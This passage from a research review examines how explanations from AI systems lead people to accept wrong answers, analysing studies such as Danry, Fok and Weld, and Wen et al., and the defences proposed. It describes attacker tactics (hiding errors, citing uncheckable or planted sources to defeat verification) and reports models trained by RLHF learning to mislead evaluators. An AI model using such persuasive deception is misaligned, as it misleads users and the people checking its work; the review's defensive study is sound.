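Langer and colleagues' less famous second experiment may be more relevant to experts. They posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Of the doctors, 55% returned it if the covering letter followed a form the researchers thought familiar, such as a polite request with a signature, and 32% if it didn't. The other group, if anything, leaned the other way (20% and 37%). The samples are again small, but the results suggest that a cue works on people who have learned to expect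 it. An invented trial in the format of a medical journal might therefore reassure a doctor more than it would reassure a patient.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Its 30 participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

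Both kinds of explanation produced similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than with no explanation. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, while four out of ten did in each group that got an explanation. Eiband and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because the groups were small, and point out that choosing a lunch carries little risk.

The placebic text also contained some information. Participants read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The "since" clause adds nothing, but the promise of the best result does, and the no-explanation group apparently never saw that promise. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been acting on the promise rather than on the mere presence of a reason.

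A plausible explanation does not always persuade people, and can even reduce agreement. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. Most people tended to follow their own intuition.

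### Deciding whether to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose how much effort to put in. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes almost no work but risks an error. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier than doing the task alone.

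This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photograph of a meal and explain its total by listing a figure for each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total yourself, so you might as well accept or ignore the answer without checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test the idea in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

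On easy mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive. On hard mazes, where finding the exit without help took real effort, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice.

The format of the explanation also affected how much people overrelied on it. Some participants got the path as a list of directions (such as "left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the test was small, with about three wrong answers per person.

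As the theory predicts, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer on a hard maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could trade part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results are consistent with people weighing effort against reward, but they come from honest explanations of wrong answers. The explanations showed the path going through a wall, which exposed the error. An attacker would try to hide the error, which is difficult in a maze because no legal path leads to a wrong exit. The attacker could still replace the highlights with written directions, which contain the same error but take much longer to check. These studies suggest that people would then lose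 the benefit of the explanation, but would not trust the answer more than if they had no explanation.

By the same reasoning, an attacker could cite a paywalled article less for its authority than to make a claim look checkable, even though checking it would be too slow to bother with. In a related position paper, Fan and colleagues expected people to inspect an AI's output more closely when mistakes have serious consequences, but to skip the inspection under time pressure. A doctor in an emergency department faces both serious consequences and time pressure.

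### Having no way to check

Effort doesn't help readers if checking the explanation can't tell them whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems in which finding a solution may take very long but checking a proposed one is quick. A highlighted path through a maze, for example, is quick to check.

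Most explanations do not let the reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI judging whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the opening. The highlighted words are positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the answer is wrong. A user who reads only the highlights will find the explanation convincing. The same style of explanation works well for a factual question. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

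To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Their standard of success was *complementary performance*, meaning the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Complementary performance in all five |
| No | 21 | No complementary performance |
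| No | 3 | Complementary performance, but the AI's answer and confidence score achieved it without the explanation |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already known. Someone who expected the theory to hold could easily have judged a borderline case in its favour. The maze experiments are already counted as one of the five successes, so they don't provide separate support.

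Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the user must decide which exit has the shortest path from the start. Drawing a path to one exit doesn't help much, because the user still has to find paths to the other two. They expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help. Choosing the investment that suits a client best is also a comparison, so if the investment assistant's explanation discusses only option A, the adviser still has to work out what B would have offered.

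Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If an AI guessed the exit of a maze and then found a legal path to it, the path would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer but still prove the answer right. A faithful list of the factors behind a medical recommendation might not show that the recommendation is right. Their argument seems correct for the user's immediate purpose, though it assumes that the evidence is genuine. The quoted sentence about Einstein verifies the answer only if the encyclopaedia contains it. An attacker who invents a quotation can make an unverifiable answer look verified, and the user would have to check the source to find out.

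The explanation based on the effort of checking is closely related to the one based on verifiability. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and say that an explanation can help by making verification easier without making it complete. The two accounts differ when people are willing to work hard but the explanation gives them nothing they can use to check the answer. For example, paying people a bonus to judge the film-review highlights won't help unless they go back to the full review.

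### When accepting the answer is reasonable

Even a careful, sensible person may accept a wrong answer that is well explained, because a good explanation is often evidence that an answer is right. People do seem to treat explanations as evidence. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

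Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to update a belief on evidence like this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the investment assistant is right 80% of the time. Convincing explanations accompany 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and the adviser has learned this from experience. When an explanation is convincing, the probability that the answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.92$$

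An attacker then rewrites the explanations so that 90% of the wrong answers are convincing too. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing, before the attack | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Unconvincing, before the attack | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| Convincing, during the attack | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Unconvincing, during the attack | 80 | 20 | 80% |

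During the attack, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. The answer has an 80% chance of being right whether the explanation is convincing or not, but an adviser who doesn't know about the attack still puts the chance at 92% after reading a convincing one.

Now suppose that a wrong decision costs 100 units, and that a thorough check costs 10 and always finds the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the assistant is right, checking pays when

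$$100 \times (1 - p) > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.9$$

At 92%, accepting the answer has an expected loss of about 8, which is less than the cost of a check, so the adviser accepts it without checking. But the true expected loss during the attack is 20, so the attacker has prevented a check that was worth making.

Before the attack, the adviser's policy of accepting convincing answers and checking the rest was a good one. It cost 8,200 units over 1,000 answers, compared with 10,000 for checking everything and 20,000 for accepting everything. During the attack, it cost 19,000 because one of the facts the adviser's reasoning depended on was no longer true, though the reasoning itself was no worse.

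A much weaker attack would also have been enough to make checking worthwhile. The true probability that a convincingly explained answer is right falls below 90% once more than 40% of wrong answers come with convincing explanations, up from 30%. The attacker also doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. If every explanation became convincing, the probability would again be 80%, because the explanations would no longer help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

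The cost of a check matters more. If it were 5 units instead of 10, the adviser would check even at 92% and catch the errors. If it were 30, checking wouldn't be worthwhile even for an adviser who knew about the attack. With these numbers, the attack prevents a worthwhile check of a convincing answer only when the check costs between about 8 and 20 units.

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging reliance. If reliance is *outcome-graded*, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. If it is *strategy-graded*, the judgment depends on whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. When a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The usual definition of overreliance is outcome-graded, so it applies to the deceived adviser whether or not the adviser reasoned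 badly.

The weakest assumption in the example is probably the 30% figure for how often convincing explanations accompany wrong answers. Few users find out the real rate, since they may never learn which answers were wrong. They may rely instead on their experience with people, where those who give clear and detailed reasons often do know the subject. Language models can write fluent arguments for almost anything, so the real figure could be much higher even without an attacker. If a model already justified 90% of its mistakes convincingly, users would be misled just as badly with no attacker involved.

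### Telling the accounts apart

More than one account could be true, either of different people or of the same person at different times of day. The Bayesian example already includes the effort of checking, and relying on a surface cue such as a citation may be reasonable if citations have been reliable in the past. But the accounts predict different reactions to some changes.

| Change | Surface cues | Checking cost | Verifiability | Bayesian |
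|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation keeps its form but loses its content | Inattentive readers trust it as much as before | No easier to check, so no less overreliance than with no explanation | Same as for checking cost | Trust depends on how often such explanations have accompanied right answers |
| A correct answer earns more money | Readers examine the argument, so weak ones persuade less | Users check more | Helps only if a check can settle the answer | Belief stays the same, but users check more |
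| Users learn that right and wrong answers have equally good explanations | Inattentive readers still respond to the cues | Users check more, because accepting looks riskier | Users still can't verify the answer | The explanation stops affecting belief |

Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze studies, but this fits every account, because a motivated person can use a highlighted path to verify the answer. The written directions are slight evidence against the surface-cue account, since showing an explanation didn't make people accept more wrong answers. However, a list of left and right turns doesn't look very authoritative, and a confident paragraph with a citation might have persuaded more people. Task difficulty and prior knowledge also don't help much in choosing between the accounts, because they affect both how well people can judge an argument and how much effort it takes to check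 it.

A better experiment would record what people believe separately from what they do. Participants could first work through a long series of answers with feedback, to learn how explanations relate to correctness. The researchers would then improve the explanations of wrong answers without telling the participants, ask them how likely each answer is to be right, and offer to sell them a check of the answer at various prices.

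With the numbers above, a Bayesian participant who saw a convincing explanation would put the chance that the answer is right at about 92%, and would buy a check for 5 units but not for 10. A second group could go through a learning phase in which convincing explanations were equally common for right and wrong answers. Bayesian participants there would say 80% and pay 10 units for a check. If they still said 92%, the extra confidence would have to come from how the explanation looked, because their experience wouldn't support it.

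## What do experiments find about wrong answers with explanations?

To find out what an explanation adds to a wrong answer, researchers have to show some people the same wrong answer without one. Otherwise they can't tell whether the explanation persuaded anyone or whether people would have deferred to the AI anyway. Few experiments make this comparison, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) do in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*.

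About 1,200 people in the United States each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Roughly half rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE". Others also saw a short explanation, which the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-3, an early large language model. About half the verdicts were wrong, and in those cases the explanation supported the wrong verdict, much as in the study by Ajwani and colleagues.

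One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI called the headline true and explained that the organisation would launch a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

### What the verdict did on its own

The peer-reviewed version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), concentrates on the 589 people who rated headlines. Its main result is a regression, which estimates the average belief rating in each situation:

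$$\text{belief} = 1.68 + 1.94\,T + 0.71\,D - 0.07\,X - 1.72\,TD + 0.22\,TX + 0.32\,DX - 0.72\,TDX$$

*T* is 1 if the headline is true, *D* is 1 if the verdict is wrong, and *X* is 1 if there is an explanation. Otherwise each is 0. For a false headline with a wrong verdict and no explanation, only *D* is 1, so the estimate is 1.68 + 0.71 = 2.39.

| What the AI displayed | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
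|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, wrong verdicts without explanations lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points compared with correct verdicts, from 3.62 to 2.61. With explanations, the difference was 1.41 points. For false headlines, wrong verdicts raised belief by 0.71 points without explanations and by 1.03 with them. Danry and colleagues write that wrong verdicts alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and that explanations lowered it by a further 0.72, but this misreads the regression. The 1.72 is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines, so the 0.71 rise has to be added to it to get the 1.01-point fall for true headlines.

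The bare verdict therefore accounted for about 70% of the effect for both kinds of headline. An AI saying "true" or "false" without giving reasons was enough to change people's judgements substantially.

These gaps compare people who saw a wrong verdict with people who saw a correct one, so part of the 0.71 gap comes from correct verdicts making false headlines less believable. Participants' first ratings better show what they would have thought without an AI. Compared with those ratings, wrong verdicts with explanations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, though the paper reports this result with a negative F statistic, which is impossible.

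The last two rows of the table matter most for an attacker who can't change the answer, because the wrong verdict is already on the screen. Adding an explanation moved belief 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both false and true headlines. This shift is small on a scale that spans four points, and none of the published coefficients tests it separately.

But the shift was enough to reverse which headlines people found more believable. People who saw wrong verdicts without explanations still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones (2.61 against 2.39). When the verdicts came with explanations, people found the false headlines more believable (2.64 against 2.36).

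Even then, the average rating for false headlines stayed below the midpoint of 3, so participants on the whole still leaned towards disbelief. That average could hide a minority who were completely convinced. Participants rated their belief on a slider and did not have to act on it.

The claim in the preprint's title, that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI, is based on a different measure. Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved after the explanation, in either direction. Explanations for wrong verdicts moved ratings about 0.29 points further than honest ones on false headlines, and 0.40 further on true ones. This difference probably comes more from the limits of the scale than from persuasion. Someone who already rates a false headline at 1.5 can move down by only half a point when an honest explanation agrees with them, but can move up by 3.5 when a deceptive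 one disagrees.

### When explanations added nothing

Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict made no significant difference to belief in trivia. The verdict alone raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, far more than for headlines, and an explanation added 0.01 (p = 0.94). The added effect for true trivia was also not significantly different from zero (p = 0.19).

Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia, so they don't need reasons before changing their minds. Another possibility is that participants knew too little to question the verdict. If you have no idea how many lifts the Empire State Building has, an AI's answer may persuade you as much without an explanation as with one. Participants did report knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, which fits this reading. If so, an explanation matters most to people who know enough to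 doubt the answer but not enough to reject it, like the adviser who would have been uneasy about option A.

The peer-reviewed version reports the trivia results in its tables but not in its conclusions. Someone who reads only the conclusions would think that explanations strengthen wrong verdicts in general, but they did so for only one of the two sets of statements.

### Logic, reflection and knowledge

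Some explanations would not have proved the wrong verdict even if they had been true. The bus tour is an example, because an organisation can run a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". Danry and colleagues call these explanations logically invalid, and report that people believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). By their coefficients, the difference was about a quarter of a point, roughly as much as giving an explanation had added. They found no significant difference for true headlines.

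They conclude that teaching logic could protect people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because each headline had only one explanation for its wrong verdict, so the analysis compares four headlines with valid explanations to seven different headlines with invalid ones. The valid group included a claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, while the invalid group included a claim that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have doubted the Cheney claim because it is harder to believe, whatever they thought of the explanation. The published table for this analysis also lists all 11,780 headline ratings, although only 6,000 came with an explanation.

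In a later analysis in the preprint, the researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. The higher the estimate, the more people moved towards the wrong verdict. How true the statements were likely to seem made no significant difference. This agrees with the result on logic, but it relies on GPT-4's guesses about readers, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

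People who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether they can resist the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly better at resisting the explanations. The test had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants who said they trusted the AI more moved further towards its wrong verdicts, but explanations didn't significantly strengthen this link. They answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have reported trust because they had already agreed with the AI so often.

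The result on knowledge has a more striking interpretation in the papers than the numbers support. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to explained false headlines. Their evidence is a coefficient of 0.18 (p = 0.02), which is again a difference between differences. Adding up the terms that apply gives the following:

| For false headlines with a wrong verdict | Change in belief for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge |
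|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.16 |
| Explanation | −0.05 |

People who rated their knowledge highly were slightly less likely than others to believe a false headline, with or without an explanation, but an explanation removed most of that advantage. This is worrying for anyone who relies on experts to catch mistakes, although self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise.

### The quality of the explanations

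GPT-3 wrote some very odd explanations. To support the claim about Cheney, it described a photograph of a dead man in his underwear, then said in the next sentence that he was wearing an orange shirt and black trousers. Participants read this even though a selection process should have removed the worst texts. The researchers had generated five explanations in each direction for each of 40 headlines, ranked them by similarity to the headline and lack of repetition, and checked the best ones by hand, which left 28 headlines.

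A current model would write more coherent explanations, and an attacker could select from them in the same way, so the quarter of a point may underestimate what an explanation can add today. But better writing would also improve honest explanations, and we can't learn from this experiment how readers' habits have changed since.

The preprint's trivia items also contain errors. Its main example labels the statement that the black box in a plane is black as true, and classifies the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The full list of statements labels the same item as false. In another entry, the supposedly honest verdict is that Bugatti cars are made in Italy, and the reason given is that Bugatti is a French manufacturer. Two bad items out of 28 would not explain the overall trivia result, and neither affects the headlines.

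### Explanations of ordinary mistakes

Danry and colleagues chose which verdicts would be wrong. Other experiments have studied explanations of a model's real mistakes, where nobody was trying to deceive the user. They are older, but some measured decisions.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested crowd workers on beer reviews, book reviews and reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). With help from an AI classifier, they decided whether each review was positive or which of four answers was correct. About 100 people took part in each condition. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for reviews was a set of highlighted words.

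The LSAT explanations came close to what an attacker would write. No program could produce good ones at the time, so one of the researchers wrote them, using an exam preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same tone and at a similar length. Participants saw that argument whenever the AI picked that option.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence alone, and 88% with highlights for that answer. But explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, and lowered it on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong.

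The averages can hide quite a lot of harm. The AI was right on 84% of reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on its right answers would cancel a loss of about five points on its wrong ones:

$$0.84 \times 1 \approx 0.16 \times 5.25$$

An organisation that tested explanations by overall accuracy alone would conclude that they were harmless.

On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and the researchers suspect that participants learned to distrust the AI after seeing it fail. Thirty per cent of participants on the book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. One stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. They could learn this quickly because the software told them after each item whether they were right. An investment adviser might wait years for the same feedback,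 so a real attacker would probably face a less suspicious user.

Each of these results depends on very few mistakes. The AI was wrong on eight of 50 beer reviews, eight of 50 book reviews, and seven of 20 LSAT questions. A couple of unusually easy or difficult items could explain the difference between tasks.

Participants' comments afterwards give some idea of how the explanations worked. Of those who mentioned using explanations, about 30% on the review tasks said the highlights helped them read faster. These participants could easily have missed an ending like the one in Fok and Weld's film review. On the LSAT, where checking an argument takes effort, only 2% reported using the explanation to check the AI's answer.

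### Explanations from a chatbot

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations that ChatGPT wrote in fluent prose. Participants judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, on topics such as how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. ChatGPT received ten relevant passages for each claim, gave a verdict and explained it. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

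The table gives the share of claims that participants judged correctly.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The claim and the Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The claim, ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, 65% of participants' judgements agreed with it. People who had no help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the AI added only 14 percentage points to the error rate.

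Si and colleagues describe this drop as significant, but the evidence for it is borderline. Each group had only 16 people, who each saw four or five wrong explanations. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the drop is about 1.7 standard errors. The gap between wrong explanations and Wikipedia passages is wider, at 19 points, and the evidence for it is somewhat stronger.

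No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation. If verdicts alone influence people on claims like these as they did on Danry and colleagues' headlines, much of the drop would have happened without the explanations. Participants' comments suggest that the explanations had some effect. Participants often said they agreed because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, and they said this even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

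Reading an explanation was also faster, taking about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for reading the passages. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have investigated the wrong ones.

These figures make it possible to estimate how much more an attacker could achieve. With the earlier formula for final errors, a model error rate of 22%, acceptance of wrong verdicts at 65% and rejection of right ones at 13%:

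$$E = 0.22 \times 0.65 + 0.78 \times 0.13 \approx 0.24$$

This is close to the 26% error rate that Si and colleagues observed. Ordinary explanations had already led people to accept many of the wrong verdicts, so an attacker who rewrote the explanations to make everybody accept all of them would raise the error rate only to about 32%, if people kept rejecting right verdicts as often as before.

### Arguments that training made more convincing

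A model can also learn to defend wrong answers without anyone intending it. Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model would rate highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this process can reward the first model for sounding right as well as for being right.

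Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In their main task, a small language model answered two-choice questions about long passages of text and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. The 35 evaluators had experience of reading and answering questions, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

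In a second task, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write tests and run the code.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
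| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. On one set of questions, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This experiment is unusually close to the behavioural threat model because it compares different arguments for the same wrong answer, which is the comparison an attacker on the explanation would care about. Wen and colleagues don't emphasise this, but they calculated acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times. Training raised acceptance of these answers by about 24 percentage points.

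The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence, gave a consistent but false account, or made a subtle mistake about cause and effect. Nobody asked for this, so it is a reliability problem, not an attack. But someone with access to a model's training could produce the same arguments deliberately, and the training data would contain no instruction to deceive.

The time limit probably made a big difference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, so evaluators had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. With unlimited time, they might have caught many more mistakes. Wen and colleagues also began with a different set of questions and later reweighted their data, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

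The programming result has less to do with explanations, because a program is the answer itself. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and they chose this reward because it matched how the students checked code. It is therefore not very surprising that the model produced faulty programs that passed simple tests.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Doctors also follow wrong advice, although teachers and crowd workers may be easier to mislead than professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem reliable, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

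| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and radiologists would presumably have made some mistakes on these images without AI.

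The suggestion was a category on a standard scale, and the review mentions no written argument for it. If there was none, this experiment shows that an attacker may need to add little to a wrong answer to mislead readers. Only a fifth of the inexperienced readers' ratings were still correct, so a persuasive paragraph could have lowered their accuracy only by that fifth. It could have lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by much more.

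Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, according to the review, which presumably means ten times the odds. The review also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

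*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased responses removed much of this benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. So adding an explanation doesn't necessarily offset bad advice, though this result doesn't show that the reasoning made the diagnoses worse.

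Randomised trials can give a clearer estimate of the harm. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT-4o. The related preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares erroneous with error-free recommendations for AI-trained physicians who can choose whether to use the advice. This is a sensible way to measure the harm from wrong advice, but it can't separate the effect of the wrong diagnosis from the effect of the argument for it. A hospital would need to know the difference before deciding whether to change its explanations or remove them.

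According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, earlier medical studies mostly assessed whether a model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations influenced physicians.

### How the results compare

The effects range from a quarter of a point on a belief scale to 24 percentage points in acceptance, largely because the experiments had different designs. Danry and colleagues added an explanation to a bare verdict, and their participants already had opinions about the news. Wen and colleagues replaced one argument with a more convincing one, for people who had little time to check it.

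Li and Yin tuned explanations against a simulated user and measured real decisions. They compared these explanations with ordinary ones, but not with answers given without an explanation. Of the studies in the table below, only *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* both includes that control and measures decisions, and its results differ between tasks. An experiment could give people a wrong answer with no explanation, with an ordinary explanation or with an adversarial one, and record their decisions. This would show how much harm explaining does and how much the attacker adds.

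| Study | People tested | Bare wrong answer as a control? | Decisions measured? | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | 589 US adults online | Yes | No, belief only | 0.25 points further towards the wrong verdict, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Danry and colleagues, trivia | About 600 US adults online | Yes | No, belief only | No significant effect |
| *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* | About 100 crowd workers per condition | Yes, with a confidence score | Yes | Lower accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions, 5% higher on book reviews |
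| Si and colleagues | 16 crowd workers per condition | No | Yes | 35% accuracy, against 49% with no help |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | 35 experienced readers | No, an earlier argument for the same answer | Yes | Acceptance up by about 24 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | No, right suggestions | Yes | Correct ratings down by 37 to 60 points, apparently with no written explanation |

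## Which defences have been shown to work?

Debate between two AI models has the strongest evidence. When people read arguments from both sides, with quotations that software had checked, they chose the right answer more often than when a single model argued for one answer. Asking people to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, or showing them arguments for and against it, also helped them when the AI was wrong, but probably hurt them somewhat when it was right. The wrong answers in these experiments came from an AI's mistakes or from an advocate whose side the researchers had chosen, not from an attacker who knew about the defence and could tailor the text to defeat it.

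A defence has to make convincing explanations rarer for wrong answers than for right ones, or give the user some other evidence that the attacker can't write. The attack on the investment adviser worked by making convincing explanations equally common for both, and a warning that makes people more suspicious of every explanation doesn't restore the difference.

### Templates, checked claims and risk warnings

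Fan and colleagues propose three defences but did not test any of them. The simplest is a fixed template that would make the system explain every answer step by step and state the limits of its certainty, leaving the language model little freedom to rephrase. This would remove flattery and emotional appeals. But the researchers' own list of adversarial framings includes step-by-step reasoning and admissions of uncertainty, so an attacker could follow the template and still mislead. The template would also apply to right and wrong answers alike. The researchers suggest repeating their experiment with templates to see whether the trust miscalibration gap shrinks. That would be a fair test, because the gap would stay the same if templates lowered trust in adversarial and benign explanations equally.

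Another proposal is to have software look up every figure and citation, label each one as verified or unverifiable, and block or downgrade explanations that fail the check. This would catch the invented trial in the drug example. It could also separate wrong answers from right ones, since real evidence for a wrong answer should be harder to find.

An attacker who knew about the check would cite real sources that don't settle the question. Option A does have the better Sharpe ratio, so that claim would be labelled "verified" even though the client can't afford the loss. The label might even help the attacker if readers took it as approval of the recommendation. A fake article planted in the hospital's library would also pass the check if the software searched that library.

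The last proposal is to adapt explanations to risk by stating uncertainty more strongly on complex subjects, giving opposing arguments to users who seem too trusting, and adding warnings to tasks with a history of errors. Some of Fan and colleagues' results support this. In medicine and health, participants gave adversarial explanations of wrong answers a mean trust score of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.76 for benign explanations. In mathematics and logic, the scores were 3.95 and 4.98 respectively. But a warning on medical answers would also appear on the correct ones, and a system that could tell which answers were wrong would do better to correct them.

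For image analysis, McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the areas people look at with the areas an explanation map highlights, since a mismatch could reveal tampering. They describe a prototype in which users sort images into poisoned and harmless ones, but give no results. They also point out that attackers can fool models of human attention.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing functions* are measures that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think at the moment they decide. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists are a familiar example, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

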